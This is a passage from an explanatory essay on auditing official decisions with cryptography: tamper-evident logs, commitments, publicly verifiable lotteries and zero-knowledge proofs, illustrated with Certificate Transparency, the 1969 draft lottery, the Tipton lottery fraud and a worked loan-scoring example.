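An agency that publishes one root a day in an official journal largely avoids this, because everybody reads the same journal. Systems that need an answer within seconds can rely on independent witnesses. Each witness signs a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last root it signed, and users accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

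### The precedent on the web

The web already uses tamper-evident logs on a very large scale. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it relies on a certificate, a statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site, signed by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers trust many authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued themselves a certificate for Google's domains, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

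Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built as Merkle trees. An authority submits each certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it, usually within a day. Since 2018, Chrome has refused new certificates that lack these promises. An authority can still issue a bad certificate, but for Chrome to accept it, the authority has to submit it to public logs, where the site's owner can find it.

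In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, issued by a subsidiary of the security firm Symantec. Symantec blamed testing by employees and reported 23 such certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec's next count added 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer used the logs to find more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. After a long investigation, the browser makers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. The logs provided the evidence, but Symantec changed its conduct because Google and Mozilla could put it out of the certificate business.

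Somebody also has to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. The certificates sat in public logs for months, some for more than a year, and Cloudflare's monitoring missed them.

Checking a log against its root also can't show why the two don't match. In 2021 one flipped bit, probably from a hardware fault, left a log run by the company DigiCert permanently inconsistent with a root it had already signed, and DigiCert had to retire the log. Anyone could see that something had changed, but a forger making the same change would have produced the same hashes.

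This precedent applies less well to decisions about people. Certificates are public, so a site owner can search the logs for its own name and an outsider like Ayer can look for patterns. In a log of sealed decisions, applicants can check only their own entries, so an overseer with the power to open the others has to check those and look for patterns.

### What a sound log can still miss

A log cannot reveal decisions that nobody entered in it, such as a favour that an official grants by telephone. Browsers deal with this problem by refusing unlogged certificates, and a legislature could similarly give a decision no legal effect unless it comes with a proof that it is in the log. Offices could also give applicants a signed receipt, so that an office could not lose an application and then deny having received it. These measures depend on the person affected having something to present. They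 do little for someone whom a tax office picks for scrutiny without logging the decision, since that person may never know about it.

The log also doesn't catch false inputs. If a caseworker types an income of 31,000 instead of 13,000, the log will preserve the mistake, and the program will apply the right rule to the wrong number. The office can reduce this risk by sending applicants their own sealed inputs with the values of *r*, because applicants know what they earn and can spot errors.

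A decision-maker may also be unable or unwilling to open a commitment. It may have published 32 random bytes with no file behind them, destroyed *r*, or refused to reveal *r*. Kroll and colleagues compare this to the board game *Diplomacy*, in which players write their moves in secret and hand them to a game master in envelopes. Players can't change their moves after that, but they can still write nonsense, which the game master has to reject. When a commitment fails to open, everyone can see that the committer has misbehaved, but not how. A zero-knowledge proof made alongside the commitment can rule out nonsense in advance, though it can't stop anyone from destroying records later.

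Courts can respond to missing evidence with an adverse inference, which assumes that the evidence would have hurt whoever got rid of it. Kroll and colleagues cite Rule 37(e)(2)(A) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it. Destroying *r* is therefore a poor strategy, because the court may assume that the file's contents were damaging.

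But the rule applies only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information. An agency that loses its keys through a careless backup escapes the presumption, and intent is hard to prove when the evidence is gone. A safer rule would require the decision-maker to deposit each *r* and the record it opens with a court or regulator when it publishes the commitment. This brings back a trusted custodian, but the custodian can't alter the records without anyone noticing.

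### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.

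The article lists specific data to log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. For these, the log must cover at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The compliance guide *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record.

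Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or market them under their own name. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes.

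Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute about a decision. In the visa lottery, a log entry from 5 October 2010 would have been six months old on 5 April 2011, almost four weeks before the department posted the results. A period "appropriate to the intended purpose" ought to be longer in such a case, but the provider is the first to judge how long.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. For the second group, the EU also allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

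Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not require logs to be tamper-evident. A text file that the system writes automatically could satisfy the wording of Article 12, even if an administrator can edit it. Article 15 requires cybersecurity, but mainly against attacks by unauthorised outsiders, whereas a commitment protects against tampering by the organisation that keeps the log. The omission is a pity, because an organisation that already has to keep the log could publish its root hash daily with very little extra work.

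### Choosing which promise can break

Most logs have to last much longer than six months, and cryptography weakens over time. The effect on old records depends on the kind of commitment, because no commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, that is, secure in both ways against someone with unlimited computing power.

A commitment cannot be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If one property is perfect, the other holds only because some calculation is too hard to carry out. If the commitment is perfectly hiding, the published value must fit every possible file equally well, or it would reveal something about the committed file. So for any other file *m*′, there is some *r*′ with Com(*m*′; *r*′) = Com(*m*; *r*), and a committer with unlimited computing power could find it and open the commitment to *m*′. If the commitment is perfectly binding, the published value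 fits only one file, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could find that file by trying every *m* and *r* until one matched.

Pedersen commitments are the standard example of perfect hiding. They use two public elements *g* and *h* of a mathematical group with *q* elements, where *q* is a large prime, and treat the record as a number *m*:

Com(*m*; *r*) = *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ.

For each *m* there is exactly one *r* between 0 and *q* − 1 that gives the published value, so the value reveals nothing about *m*. Binding depends on nobody knowing the number *x* for which *h* = *g*ˣ, though a large quantum computer could find it. Anyone who learned *x* could open the commitment to any *m*′ by setting *r*′ = *r* + (*m* − *m*′)/*x*, modulo *q*.

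| Kind of commitment | Secrecy if the cryptography fails | Evidence if the cryptography fails |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly hiding | Survives | The committer can open old commitments to whatever it likes |
| Perfectly binding | Anyone with a copy can read the contents | Survives |
| Hash-based, as above | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack |

For personal data, perfect hiding seems the better choice. If the binding weakens, a decision-maker who acts in time can renew the evidence, but it can't take back a published commitment whose secrecy is failing. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, according to the US National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. Published commitments wouldn't need to be intercepted, so anyone could save them to read later. For a rule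 that will eventually become public, perfect binding makes more sense.

Old records can remain trustworthy after their hash function is weakened. In 2017, researchers at Google and CWI Amsterdam produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. A cheat could use this attack by preparing both documents before committing. But someone who committed to one file without preparing a second would have to find another file that matches the existing hash, which is a much harder problem.

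### Renewing old records

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name the algorithms. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies nonetheless now plan to replace their own older cryptography in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

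Someone responsible for an archive of commitments can't tell from the statement whether the archive is affected. The NSA's advice from three days earlier gives a hint. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency told operators of national security systems to inventory their public-key algorithms, the family that includes digital signatures. Pedersen commitments usually rest on the same mathematics as many of those signatures, but hash functions do not. It would be reasonable to worry more about the signatures on a log's roots than about the hashes inside it, though the statement does not confirm this.

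Moving everything to the newer standards once will not be enough either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers. In November, Anthropic released separate results about the lattice mathematics behind several of the newer standards, including one for signatures. The CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, found that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far from practical. The group still expects the attack to improve, and recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and building systems in which each scheme can be replaced quickly.

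To renew a record, the decision-maker makes a new commitment with a stronger scheme and publishes it with a reliable date while the old scheme is still sound. The new commitment has to cover the file *m*, the value *r* and the old commitment. If it covered only the old commitment, a decision-maker who later broke the old scheme could still open the old commitment to a different file. When a court asks for the record, the decision-maker opens both commitments. The new one shows that the decision-maker already held this *m* and *r* when nobody could have forged them.

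That argument depends on knowing when forgery became possible, and the joint statement makes this hard to establish. Anthropic and OpenAI are understandably withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. If an agency renews its records in 2027, an opponent in court could argue that somebody could already forge them. An agency that renews its whole log every year or two, regardless of news, has a much better answer, since most of its records will have a renewal date from well before anyone had reason to doubt the old scheme.

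## Making random choices that nobody can steer

Once the program and the list of cases are sealed, a decision-maker can still influence the results in one way, by controlling any random numbers the program uses.

### Why officials use chance

When there are more deserving applicants than places, a lottery gives them all the same chance and keeps officials from picking favourites. Randomness also makes a system harder to game. For example, tax evaders can't adjust their returns to avoid a random audit. Kroll and colleagues mention software that randomizes police patrols at Los Angeles airport, and research suggesting that random changes in procedure make guards more vigilant by relieving their boredom.

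A lottery operator must not be able to control or predict the result, because an operator who can predict the winning position can put a friend in it. In tax audits and security checks, the people who might be selected must not be able to predict the result either.

But as with the coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, an operator can keep drawing until the wanted result comes up. Suppose a favoured person wins 1 percent of fair draws. An operator who secretly draws up to 500 times has a 99.3 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of getting a draw in which that person wins. With 69 draws, the chance is already just over 50 percent. At one draw a second, 500 draws take just over eight minutes. If two friends each have an independent 1 percent chance, getting both onto the same list takes 10,000 draws on average, or less than three hours at the same rate.

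The approved program would have produced the published list, and the list would pass the test of application dates described earlier. A log wouldn't reveal the earlier draws either if the operator recorded only the last one.

### One seed, drawn last

Programmers first replace each call for a random number with a value computed from one short random input, the seed. For instance, the program can use H(seed ‖ 1), H(seed ‖ 2) and so on, where H is a hash function. People without the seed can't tell these values from truly random ones, but anyone who has it can repeat the entire run.

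Turning the random values into choices can favor some choices over others. Suppose a program picks one of 100 entries by dividing a random byte, a number from 0 to 255, by 100 and taking the remainder. Each of the first 56 entries then has three chances in 256 of being picked, while each of the other 44 has two. To make the chances equal, the program should discard any byte above 199 and take the next one.

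A 256-bit seed also can't produce every possible ordering of a long list. There are 2²⁵⁶ such seeds, and a list of 58 entries has more orderings than that. A specification therefore can't require all orderings to be equally likely. It can make the slightly weaker requirement that no feasible calculation could distinguish the algorithm's orderings from truly random ones.

Next, the decision-maker has to commit to the list of cases and their order before the seed exists. If the order can still change, an operator who knows the seed can work out which position wins and move a friend into it. Adding one dummy entry can change every pick in the shuffle, so an operator who can add entries can effectively draw again.

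This is harder when cases arrive one at a time, because an official can hold a case back until a convenient number comes up. Kroll and colleagues suggest computing a separate seed for each case from several ingredients, roughly

seed = H(outside value ‖ decision-maker's secret value ‖ case identifier).

Each case's identifier must be something the decision-maker can't change, such as a social security number, so that a case's place in the queue makes no difference. The decision-maker commits to the secret value long before anyone knows the outside value. Audits and security checks need this secret because, if all the inputs were public, a smuggler could calculate whether the guards would search him.

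### Drawing in public

The outside value can come from a public ceremony with dice or numbered balls. Such a ceremony can fail even when everyone is honest, and cheats can tamper with it by weighting the dice or by chilling certain balls so that whoever draws them can feel which ones to take.

On 26 November 1969, President Nixon ordered a random sequence for drafting men into the US armed forces. Rosenbaum (1970) reported in the *New York Times* that the order didn't say how to choose the sequence. Officials decided to put the 366 possible birthdays into capsules and draw them from a large bowl. Men would be called up in the order their birthdays were drawn. According to LibreTexts' *The Vietnam War Draft Lottery*, the armed forces eventually called men with the first 195 birthdays drawn.

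*Nonrandom Risk* explains that officials had put the capsules into a box month by month, from January to December, and then mixed them too little. With thorough mixing, each month's draft numbers should average about 183.5. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported an average of 225.8 for March and 121.5 for December. Of the 31 birthdays in December, 26 were among the 195 called, compared with 10 of the 31 in March. (Kroll and colleagues cite this lottery but have the bias backwards, with too many men from early in the year.)

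Every month from January to June averaged above 183.5, and every month from July to December averaged below it. There are 924 ways to choose which six months are above average, and only two of them put January to June on one side and July to December on the other, so the odds of such a split are about 1 in 460. A critic quoted by the Crimson put them at 1 in 500.

Millions of people could watch the draw on live television, but watching is a poor way to judge whether capsules are well mixed. Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, warned that mixing capsules in a bowl does not easily produce randomness. For the next lottery, officials drew dates from one drum and draft numbers from another. This was an improvement because the pairing is random if either drum is well mixed.

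A seed makes a ceremony more reliable because the ceremony has to produce only one short number, and a program does the mixing. Even a biased die is usable. If it lands on six half the time, the most likely sequence of 100 rolls still has only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of occurring.

### The certified machine

Many lotteries replaced balls with computers, which outside experts could test and certify. Eddie Tipton directed information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran the Hot Lotto game and built drawing machines for state lotteries. In December 2010 he bought the winning ticket for a Hot Lotto jackpot advertised at $16.5 million. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay intermediaries who would not identify the ticket's owner, and investigators traced the purchase to Tipton through a shop's security video.

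The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes what an analyst found in that state's machines. One file differed from the version that the association had sent for outside verification. The machine drew numbers properly on most days, but it switched to a predictable seed if the draw took place after 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday that was also the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year. It computed this seed from facts such as its own name and the range of numbers in the game. The analyst identified four affected draws of Wisconsin's Megabucks game.

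Tests on any other day would have found nothing wrong. Robert Rhodes, a friend of Tipton's who collected $783,257.72 from one of the four draws, told investigators that Tipton got the file past the auditors by compiling the code on camera while an outside auditor watched online, and substituting a file with the same size and checksum as the approved one. Checksums are meant to catch accidental damage, and it is often easy to construct a second file that matches. A secure hash of the installed file would have exposed the swap if someone other than Tipton had computed it.

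The Iowa Supreme Court threw out Tipton's first conviction in June 2017 because prosecutors had missed a time limit (Laird, 2017, *Supreme Court’s lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement*). Later that month, Tipton confessed in court to rigging draws in five states, though he afterwards claimed he had been under pressure to plead guilty.

The predictable seed also helped prove the fraud. When the analyst recreated the conditions of the four draws on the original machines, the machines produced the same winning numbers. If the lottery had taken its seeds from a public source and published them with its program, anyone could have rerun each draw and checked its winning numbers the next morning.

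### Beacons

An office that needs random numbers all day can't practically roll dice in public, but it can use a beacon, a service that publishes a new random value at regular intervals. NIST's beacon publishes a signed value every minute, generated by hardware that measures quantum effects. The records form a hash chain, so NIST can't change old values without being detected. But users have to trust that nobody at NIST knew or chose a value before its release.

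Some people don't trust NIST's randomness beacon because NIST once adopted Dual EC, a random number generator that, according to Kroll and colleagues, very likely contained an NSA back door. The University of Chile's beacon addresses such doubts by mixing in earthquake readings, social media posts, a radio broadcast and blockchain data, all of which outsiders can check. In principle, somebody who controls the last input could still steer the result by trying several versions of that input before the deadline.

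An agency can reduce its dependence on a beacon by combining the beacon's value with a secret the agency has already committed to. The agency and the beacon's operator would then have to collude to control the result. The agency also has to announce in advance which value it will use, such as the one for noon on 1 May. Otherwise it can wait for a value that suits it, and a beacon that publishes every minute would give it 500 draws to choose from in just over eight hours.

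### Flipping a coin together

People who trust no common source can produce a seed themselves. The computer scientist Manuel Blum showed in the early 1980s how two people could flip a coin by telephone, and the idea works for any number of people. Suppose a group needs a random digit. Each person secretly chooses a digit from 0 to 9 and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are in, everyone reveals their digit, and the last digit of the sum is the result. If even one person chose at random, and the others chose without knowing that digit, all ten results are equally likely, so sceptics can take part and rely on their own digit.

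Without commitments, the last person to speak could choose whichever digit gave the total they wanted. Each sealed file should also contain its owner's name. Otherwise somebody could copy another person's commitment, wait for that person to reveal, and then reveal the same digit. With two participants, the total would always be even because the two digits would match.

The last person to reveal their digit can still influence the result. They already know everyone else's digit, so they can work out the result and, if they dislike it, claim that their computer has crashed. If the others start again, that person gets a second draw. If the others carry on without the missing digit, that person has chosen between two results, which raises a 1 percent chance to 1.99 percent. Nine conspirators who all wait until the end can choose which of their digits to withhold in 2⁹ = 512 ways, which gives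 them about as much power as the operator who reran the lottery 500 times. In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that two parties can never remove this advantage completely, although exchanging more rounds of messages can shrink it.

A group could require deposits and keep the deposit of anyone who refuses to reveal. This works when the stakes are low, but a US immigrant visa may be worth more to someone than any deposit the organizers could reasonably demand.

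Secret sharing is a stronger remedy. With seven participants, each can split their value into seven shares, one per person, so that any four shares are enough to rebuild it. If someone refuses to reveal their value, the others can rebuild it. But four conspirators could also rebuild everyone's values early, so the method needs an honest majority.

The group can also make the result slow to compute by feeding the revealed values into a calculation that takes about an hour, no matter how many processors a person has. Others can check the answer quickly. If everyone has to reveal within ten minutes, the last person must decide whether to reveal their value without knowing the result, unless they have a machine more than six times as fast.

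In 2019, Cloudflare, the University of Chile and other organizations launched drand, a network whose members jointly generate random values. Each member holds a share of a signing key and uses it to sign the number of each round. Once enough members have signed, anyone can combine their contributions into a single signature and hash it to get the random value. Each round has only one valid combined signature, so members who refuse to sign can delay the value but not change it. But if too many members collude, they can predict all future values.

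A visa office running one draw a year doesn't need most of these techniques. It can commit to a secret value, wait for a beacon value that it named in advance, and then reveal its secret. Only the office can refuse to reveal the secret, and everyone would see that it had refused. If it has deposited the secret with a court, refusing would achieve nothing because the court could reveal it.

### Seeds without an explanation

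Technical standards can raise the same suspicion as lotteries. Many websites use elliptic-curve cryptography for digital signatures, and it relies on curves whose equations are specified in a standard. In 2000, NIST published a set of curves with seeds supplied by the NSA. Hashing a seed with SHA-1 fixed one of the numbers in the curve's equation, so the NSA couldn't have chosen that number directly. But it could have tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. The NSA didn't explain where the seeds came from.

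The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and later forgotten the wording. The colleague who reportedly wrote the code didn't remember the details either. Solinas died in 2023, and that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find the sentences.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the seeds were "just timestamps". An ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock, had produced them without using any sentences. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure as a short program and reproduced the seeds. For P-256, one of the curves in the standard, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd the generator produced. The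 procedure also yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody has explained why the NSA skipped the others.

That leaves some room for choice, but the amount can be measured. In 2017, two critics of the curves described an attack that required about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds to choose from. Valsorda generously assumes that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. That gives 63 million × 16, or about a billion choices (roughly 2³⁰), which is a trillion times too few. A billion choices would be plenty to rig a lottery, and they rule out this attack by the NSA only because the weak curves it depends on would be so rare.

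Most specialists had trusted the curves despite the speculation, but Valsorda writes that it damaged confidence in sound systems. He now recommends the NIST curves over their best-known rival, though post-quantum methods are due to replace both. If the NSA had published its program and the clock times in 2000, other cryptographers could have repeated the procedure and seen how little freedom it left the agency.

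An explanation given afterwards is weaker evidence than one announced beforehand. Someone who can choose from ten famous constants, ten ways of writing out their digits and five hash functions has 500 possible seeds, so even a seed derived from the digits of π could have been picked for the result it gives. The NSA could have removed nearly all doubt by first publishing its program and then taking the seeds from a named event it didn't control, such as the following week's lottery draw.

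### Choosing ballots and judges

Colorado follows this order when choosing which ballots to check by hand after an election. Since 2017, counties have first submitted lists of their ballots and the machines' readings of them, along with hashes of the files. Members of the public then roll a ten-sided die twenty times at an open meeting. A public program uses the resulting 20-digit seed to select ballots, and anyone can repeat the selection. Anyone who tampered with the machines' readings would have had to do it before knowing which ballots officials would check. Georgia and Rhode Island have since used similar dice ceremonies.

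Random assignment of judges needs similar protection, because a litigant or a government may care a great deal about who hears a case. Poland has assigned judges by computer since 2018, when it was in a dispute over political control of its courts. The justice ministry refused to disclose the algorithm until the Supreme Administrative Court ruled in 2021 that it was public information. People can't tell from the algorithm alone whether an official ran each draw only once. To prove that, the ministry could publish a commitment to each day's cases and available judges, then seed the draws from a beacon value due later that day.

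## Proving that a secret rule was applied

A court can open a sealed rule, rerun a disputed case and compare the results, but the public can't do this without learning the rule. The decision-maker could show the rule to a trusted go-between who vouches that it was followed, but go-betweens sometimes betray that trust. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, retell how Goethe, when selling a poem, left his secret minimum price with his lawyer. The lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then offer exactly that much. Zero-knowledge proofs, which date from 1985, make the go-between unnecessary.

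### What makes a proof zero-knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover, who knows a secret, and a verifier, who doesn't. It has three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts it only with negligible probability, even if the prover cheats.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true, even if the verifier cheats.

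Wexler (2023) explains the idea to lawyers with a game adapted from a book by the mathematician Ron Aharoni. A man boasts that he can see at a glance how many needles a pine tree has. In a simplified version, he looks at the tree and turns away while a sceptic flips a coin. If it lands heads, she pulls off one needle and hides it; otherwise, she leaves the tree alone. He then looks again and has to say whether she removed a needle.

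He is right every time if he can count the needles, but otherwise he has to guess, and he passes each round with probability one half. His chance of guessing correctly in all 40 rounds is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. The sceptic hears only the results of her own coin flips, so she never learns how many needles there are. Cryptographers define zero knowledge in much the same way, saying that the verifier learns nothing new if she could have produced the whole exchange by herself.

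The pine tree game falls short of this if the sceptic cheats. She could shake the tree without checking whether a needle fell, and his answer would tell her something she didn't know. Protocols for digital data can prevent this. Suppose an office has sealed its rule *m* twice, using the Pedersen commitments described earlier with different random values *r* and *s*:

*C* = *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ and *C*′ = *g*ᵐ*h*ˢ.

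The office wants to prove that both contain the same rule. Dividing one by the other cancels *g*ᵐ and leaves *D* = *C*/*C*′ = *h*ᵈ, where *d* = *r* − *s*. If the rules differed, *g* would not cancel, and the office could find such a *d* only by breaking the commitment scheme. It therefore has to prove only that it knows *d*. Each round has three steps:

1. The office picks a random number *k* and sends *T* = *h*ᵏ.
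2. The verifier flips a coin.
3. If the coin lands heads, the office reveals *k*, and the verifier checks that *h*ᵏ = *T*. If it lands tails, the office reveals *z* = *k* + *d* (modulo *q*, the size of the group), and the verifier checks that *h*ᶻ = *T* × *D*.

An office that could give both answers could subtract one from the other and find *d*. An office that doesn't know *d* can therefore prepare an answer for only one result of the coin toss, so it again passes each round with probability one half. An honest office's answers reveal nothing about *d*, because *k* is random and hides *d* in the sum. The verifier could have produced a tails round herself by picking *z* first and calculating a *T* that fits.

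This also means a recording of the exchange proves nothing to anyone else, since the agency and a friendly verifier could have agreed on the coin flips beforehand. The agency also can't run 40 rounds with every member of the public. Instead, it can prepare all the rounds at once, hash its messages, and use the bits of the hash as the coin flips. Anyone can check the proof later without contacting the agency.

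But a cheat can now retry in private, changing a message and hashing again until the flips come out right. At a billion attempts a second, beating 40 rounds would take about 18 minutes on average. A proof of this kind therefore needs about 128 rounds, which would take the same machine far longer than the age of the universe to beat.

### A short proof for a long calculation

Two research groups showed in 1986 that any conventional mathematical proof about digital data can be turned into a zero-knowledge proof. The data can include a program and everything it computed, so a decision-maker can prove that it ran a secret program correctly. Modern systems start by turning the program into arithmetic constraints, which are equations that all hold only if every step of the calculation is correct.

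Suppose a lender has a secret scoring rule. Applicants get 3 points for every thousand dollars of income, lose 15 for each missed payment, and need at least 100 points to be approved. The lender also records gender as 0 or 1, but gives it a weight of 0. An applicant with an income of $42,000, two missed payments and a recorded gender of 1 scores 126 − 30 + 0 = 96, so the lender refuses the loan.

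If the weights are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, and the inputs are *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the score *s* comes from four equations:

*p*₁ = *w*₁*x*₁, *p*₂ = *w*₂*x*₂, *p*₃ = *w*₃*x*₃, *s* = *p*₁ − *p*₂ + *p*₃.

The lender must also show that *s* is below the threshold *t*. Equations can't express "below" directly, so the lender writes the shortfall in binary:

*t* − 1 − *s* = *b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + … + 128*b*₇.

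Here the shortfall is 100 − 1 − 96 = 3, or 00000011 in binary. Eight more equations, of the form *b*(1 − *b*) = 0, force each digit to be 0 or 1. If the applicant had scored 100 or more, the shortfall would be negative and no eight binary digits could represent it.

Those 13 equations cover the whole rule. Checking that the weights and inputs match their commitments requires many more, and with SHA-256, hashing even a short file takes more than 20,000.

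The lender could prove that the equations hold by listing all the values, but that would reveal the rule. A succinct proof system instead packs the values into a polynomial *P*(*x*) that equals zero at *x* = 1, 2, …, *n* exactly when all *n* equations hold. In that case *P* is divisible by *Z*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)…(*x* − *n*), so there is a polynomial *Q* for which

*P*(*x*) = *Z*(*x*)*Q*(*x*).

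The verifier checks this at a single random point, with the values disguised so that they reveal nothing. Two different polynomials can agree at no more points than the higher of their degrees. With a million equations and about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, a false claim passes with a probability below 1 in 2²³⁰. The proof can be short because one check covers every equation.

The prover must not know the random point in advance, or it could construct a false *P* that passes only there. Many systems therefore begin with a setup that picks the point, publishes disguised values computed from it, and destroys the point itself. *On deploying succinct zero-knowledge proofs*, a thesis by Madars Virza, warns that anyone who learned the secret point could prove false statements undetected. It describes how several parties can carry out the setup together, so that it is secure if at least one of them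 is honest. Some newer systems need no secret setup, but their proofs are longer.

### Three commitments and a proof

Kroll and colleagues use these tools to tie each decision to the registered rule. The decision-maker publishes commitment A to its rule, commitment B to the inputs of a case, and commitment C to the outcome. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the outcome in C.

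For the refused applicant, A contains the weights 3, 15 and 0 and the threshold 100. B contains the inputs 42, 2 and 1, and C contains "refused". The proof shows that the lender knows values that open all three commitments and satisfy the equations.

The lender gives the applicant the random values that open B and C. She can then confirm that the lender used her correct income and payment record, that the proof is valid, and that A is the commitment the lender registered before she applied. She doesn't learn the weights or her score. The public sees only the commitments and proofs, and can check that every logged decision refers to the same A. A court can order the lender to open all three commitments, and can then recompute the score of 96 and consider whether the rule was lawful.

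Canetti and colleagues point out that an outcome alone can still reveal a lot about a hidden rule. The applicant now knows that 42*w*₁ − 2*w*₂ + *w*₃ is less than *t*, and hundreds of applicants who pooled their results could narrow down the weights considerably. A zero-knowledge proof guarantees only that the proof reveals nothing about the rule beyond what the outcome does.

The equations are public too, so everyone can see that the lender uses a weighted sum of three inputs. To hide that, the lender can treat its program as secret data and use equations that describe a general-purpose processor running it. This takes more computation, because the equations have to allow for any instruction at every step.

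Such proofs might have helped at New York City's medical examiner's office. In 2011 the office began using its own software to analyze mixed DNA samples in criminal cases, after a state commission approved the software. The office refused to show defendants the code, but a federal judge ordered disclosure in 2016. According to Wexler, a defence expert then found an undisclosed function that discarded data in some circumstances, and argued that someone must have added it after the approval. The function may have affected thousands of cases.

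If the office had registered a commitment to the approved version and attached a proof to each result, an altered version could not have produced valid proofs. But if the function had been there from the start, every proof would have been valid. Wexler thinks the office had no good reason for secrecy, so disclosure was the right remedy. The proofs are more useful for programs that have to stay secret, such as those that choose which tax returns to audit.

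### Reversing the recorded gender

The proof can also cover a hypothetical decision. Kroll and colleagues suggest having the program recalculate each case with the subject's recorded gender reversed and confirm that the result is the same. For the refused applicant, this means replacing *x*₃ with 1 − *x*₃ and repeating the other steps. Both scores are 96, so the lender can prove, without revealing the scores, that she would have been refused either way.

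For some applicants, the lender can prove that reversing their gender would not change the decision even if its rule uses gender. Suppose it secretly gave 6 points to everyone with a recorded gender of 1. This applicant would score 102 and get the loan, but with her gender reversed she would score 96 and be refused, so the lender could not produce the proof. It could produce one for someone with 60 points before the bonus, who would be refused either way.

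A proof that the two scores are equal is stronger. They differ by *w*₃(1 − 2*x*₃), and since *x*₃ is 0 or 1, the difference can be zero only if *w*₃ is zero. So with a weighted sum, a single case is enough to prove that the lender ignores recorded gender for everyone. A more complicated rule might use gender only in combination with other facts, so it would need a proof about the whole rule.

For such properties, Kroll and colleagues propose a public program that examines the secret rule. The decision-maker proves what this program would output when run on the contents of A. This works for any property that a program can check, but somebody has to choose the property well. For example, a lender that rewards long job tenure would pass the gender test. Yet Kroll and colleagues mention tenure as a known proxy for gender, because women who leave work to have children lower the average tenure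 of all women.

Each proved property also gives away a little about the rule. Wexler warns that people who agree to a series of checks should consider what the answers reveal together, and make sure that all the proofs concern the same hidden file.

### Rebuilding the visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply their scheme to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, whose draw for fiscal year 2012 the State Department had to cancel in May 2011. Their redesign would run as follows:

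1. Long before the draw, the State Department publishes a commitment to its source code in the *Federal Register*. Before anyone applies, it also publishes a random value of its own.
2. People apply, and each may add a number of their own choosing to help make the seed.
3. The department publishes a commitment to all the data in the applications and to the figures it uses to calculate how many winners each region gets.
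4. A public ceremony or a group of outside organizations supplies another random value. The department combines it with its earlier value and with something unique to each entry, such as a hash of the application.
5. The department runs the program and announces the results, with a zero-knowledge proof that the registered program produced them from the registered entries.
6. An oversight body checks that the code does what the statute requires. If anyone disputes a result, a court or auditor can open the commitments and repeat the draw.

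Kroll and colleagues have the code checked after the draw, but checking it before step 1 would be more useful, because a faulty program can go through the first five steps with a valid proof.

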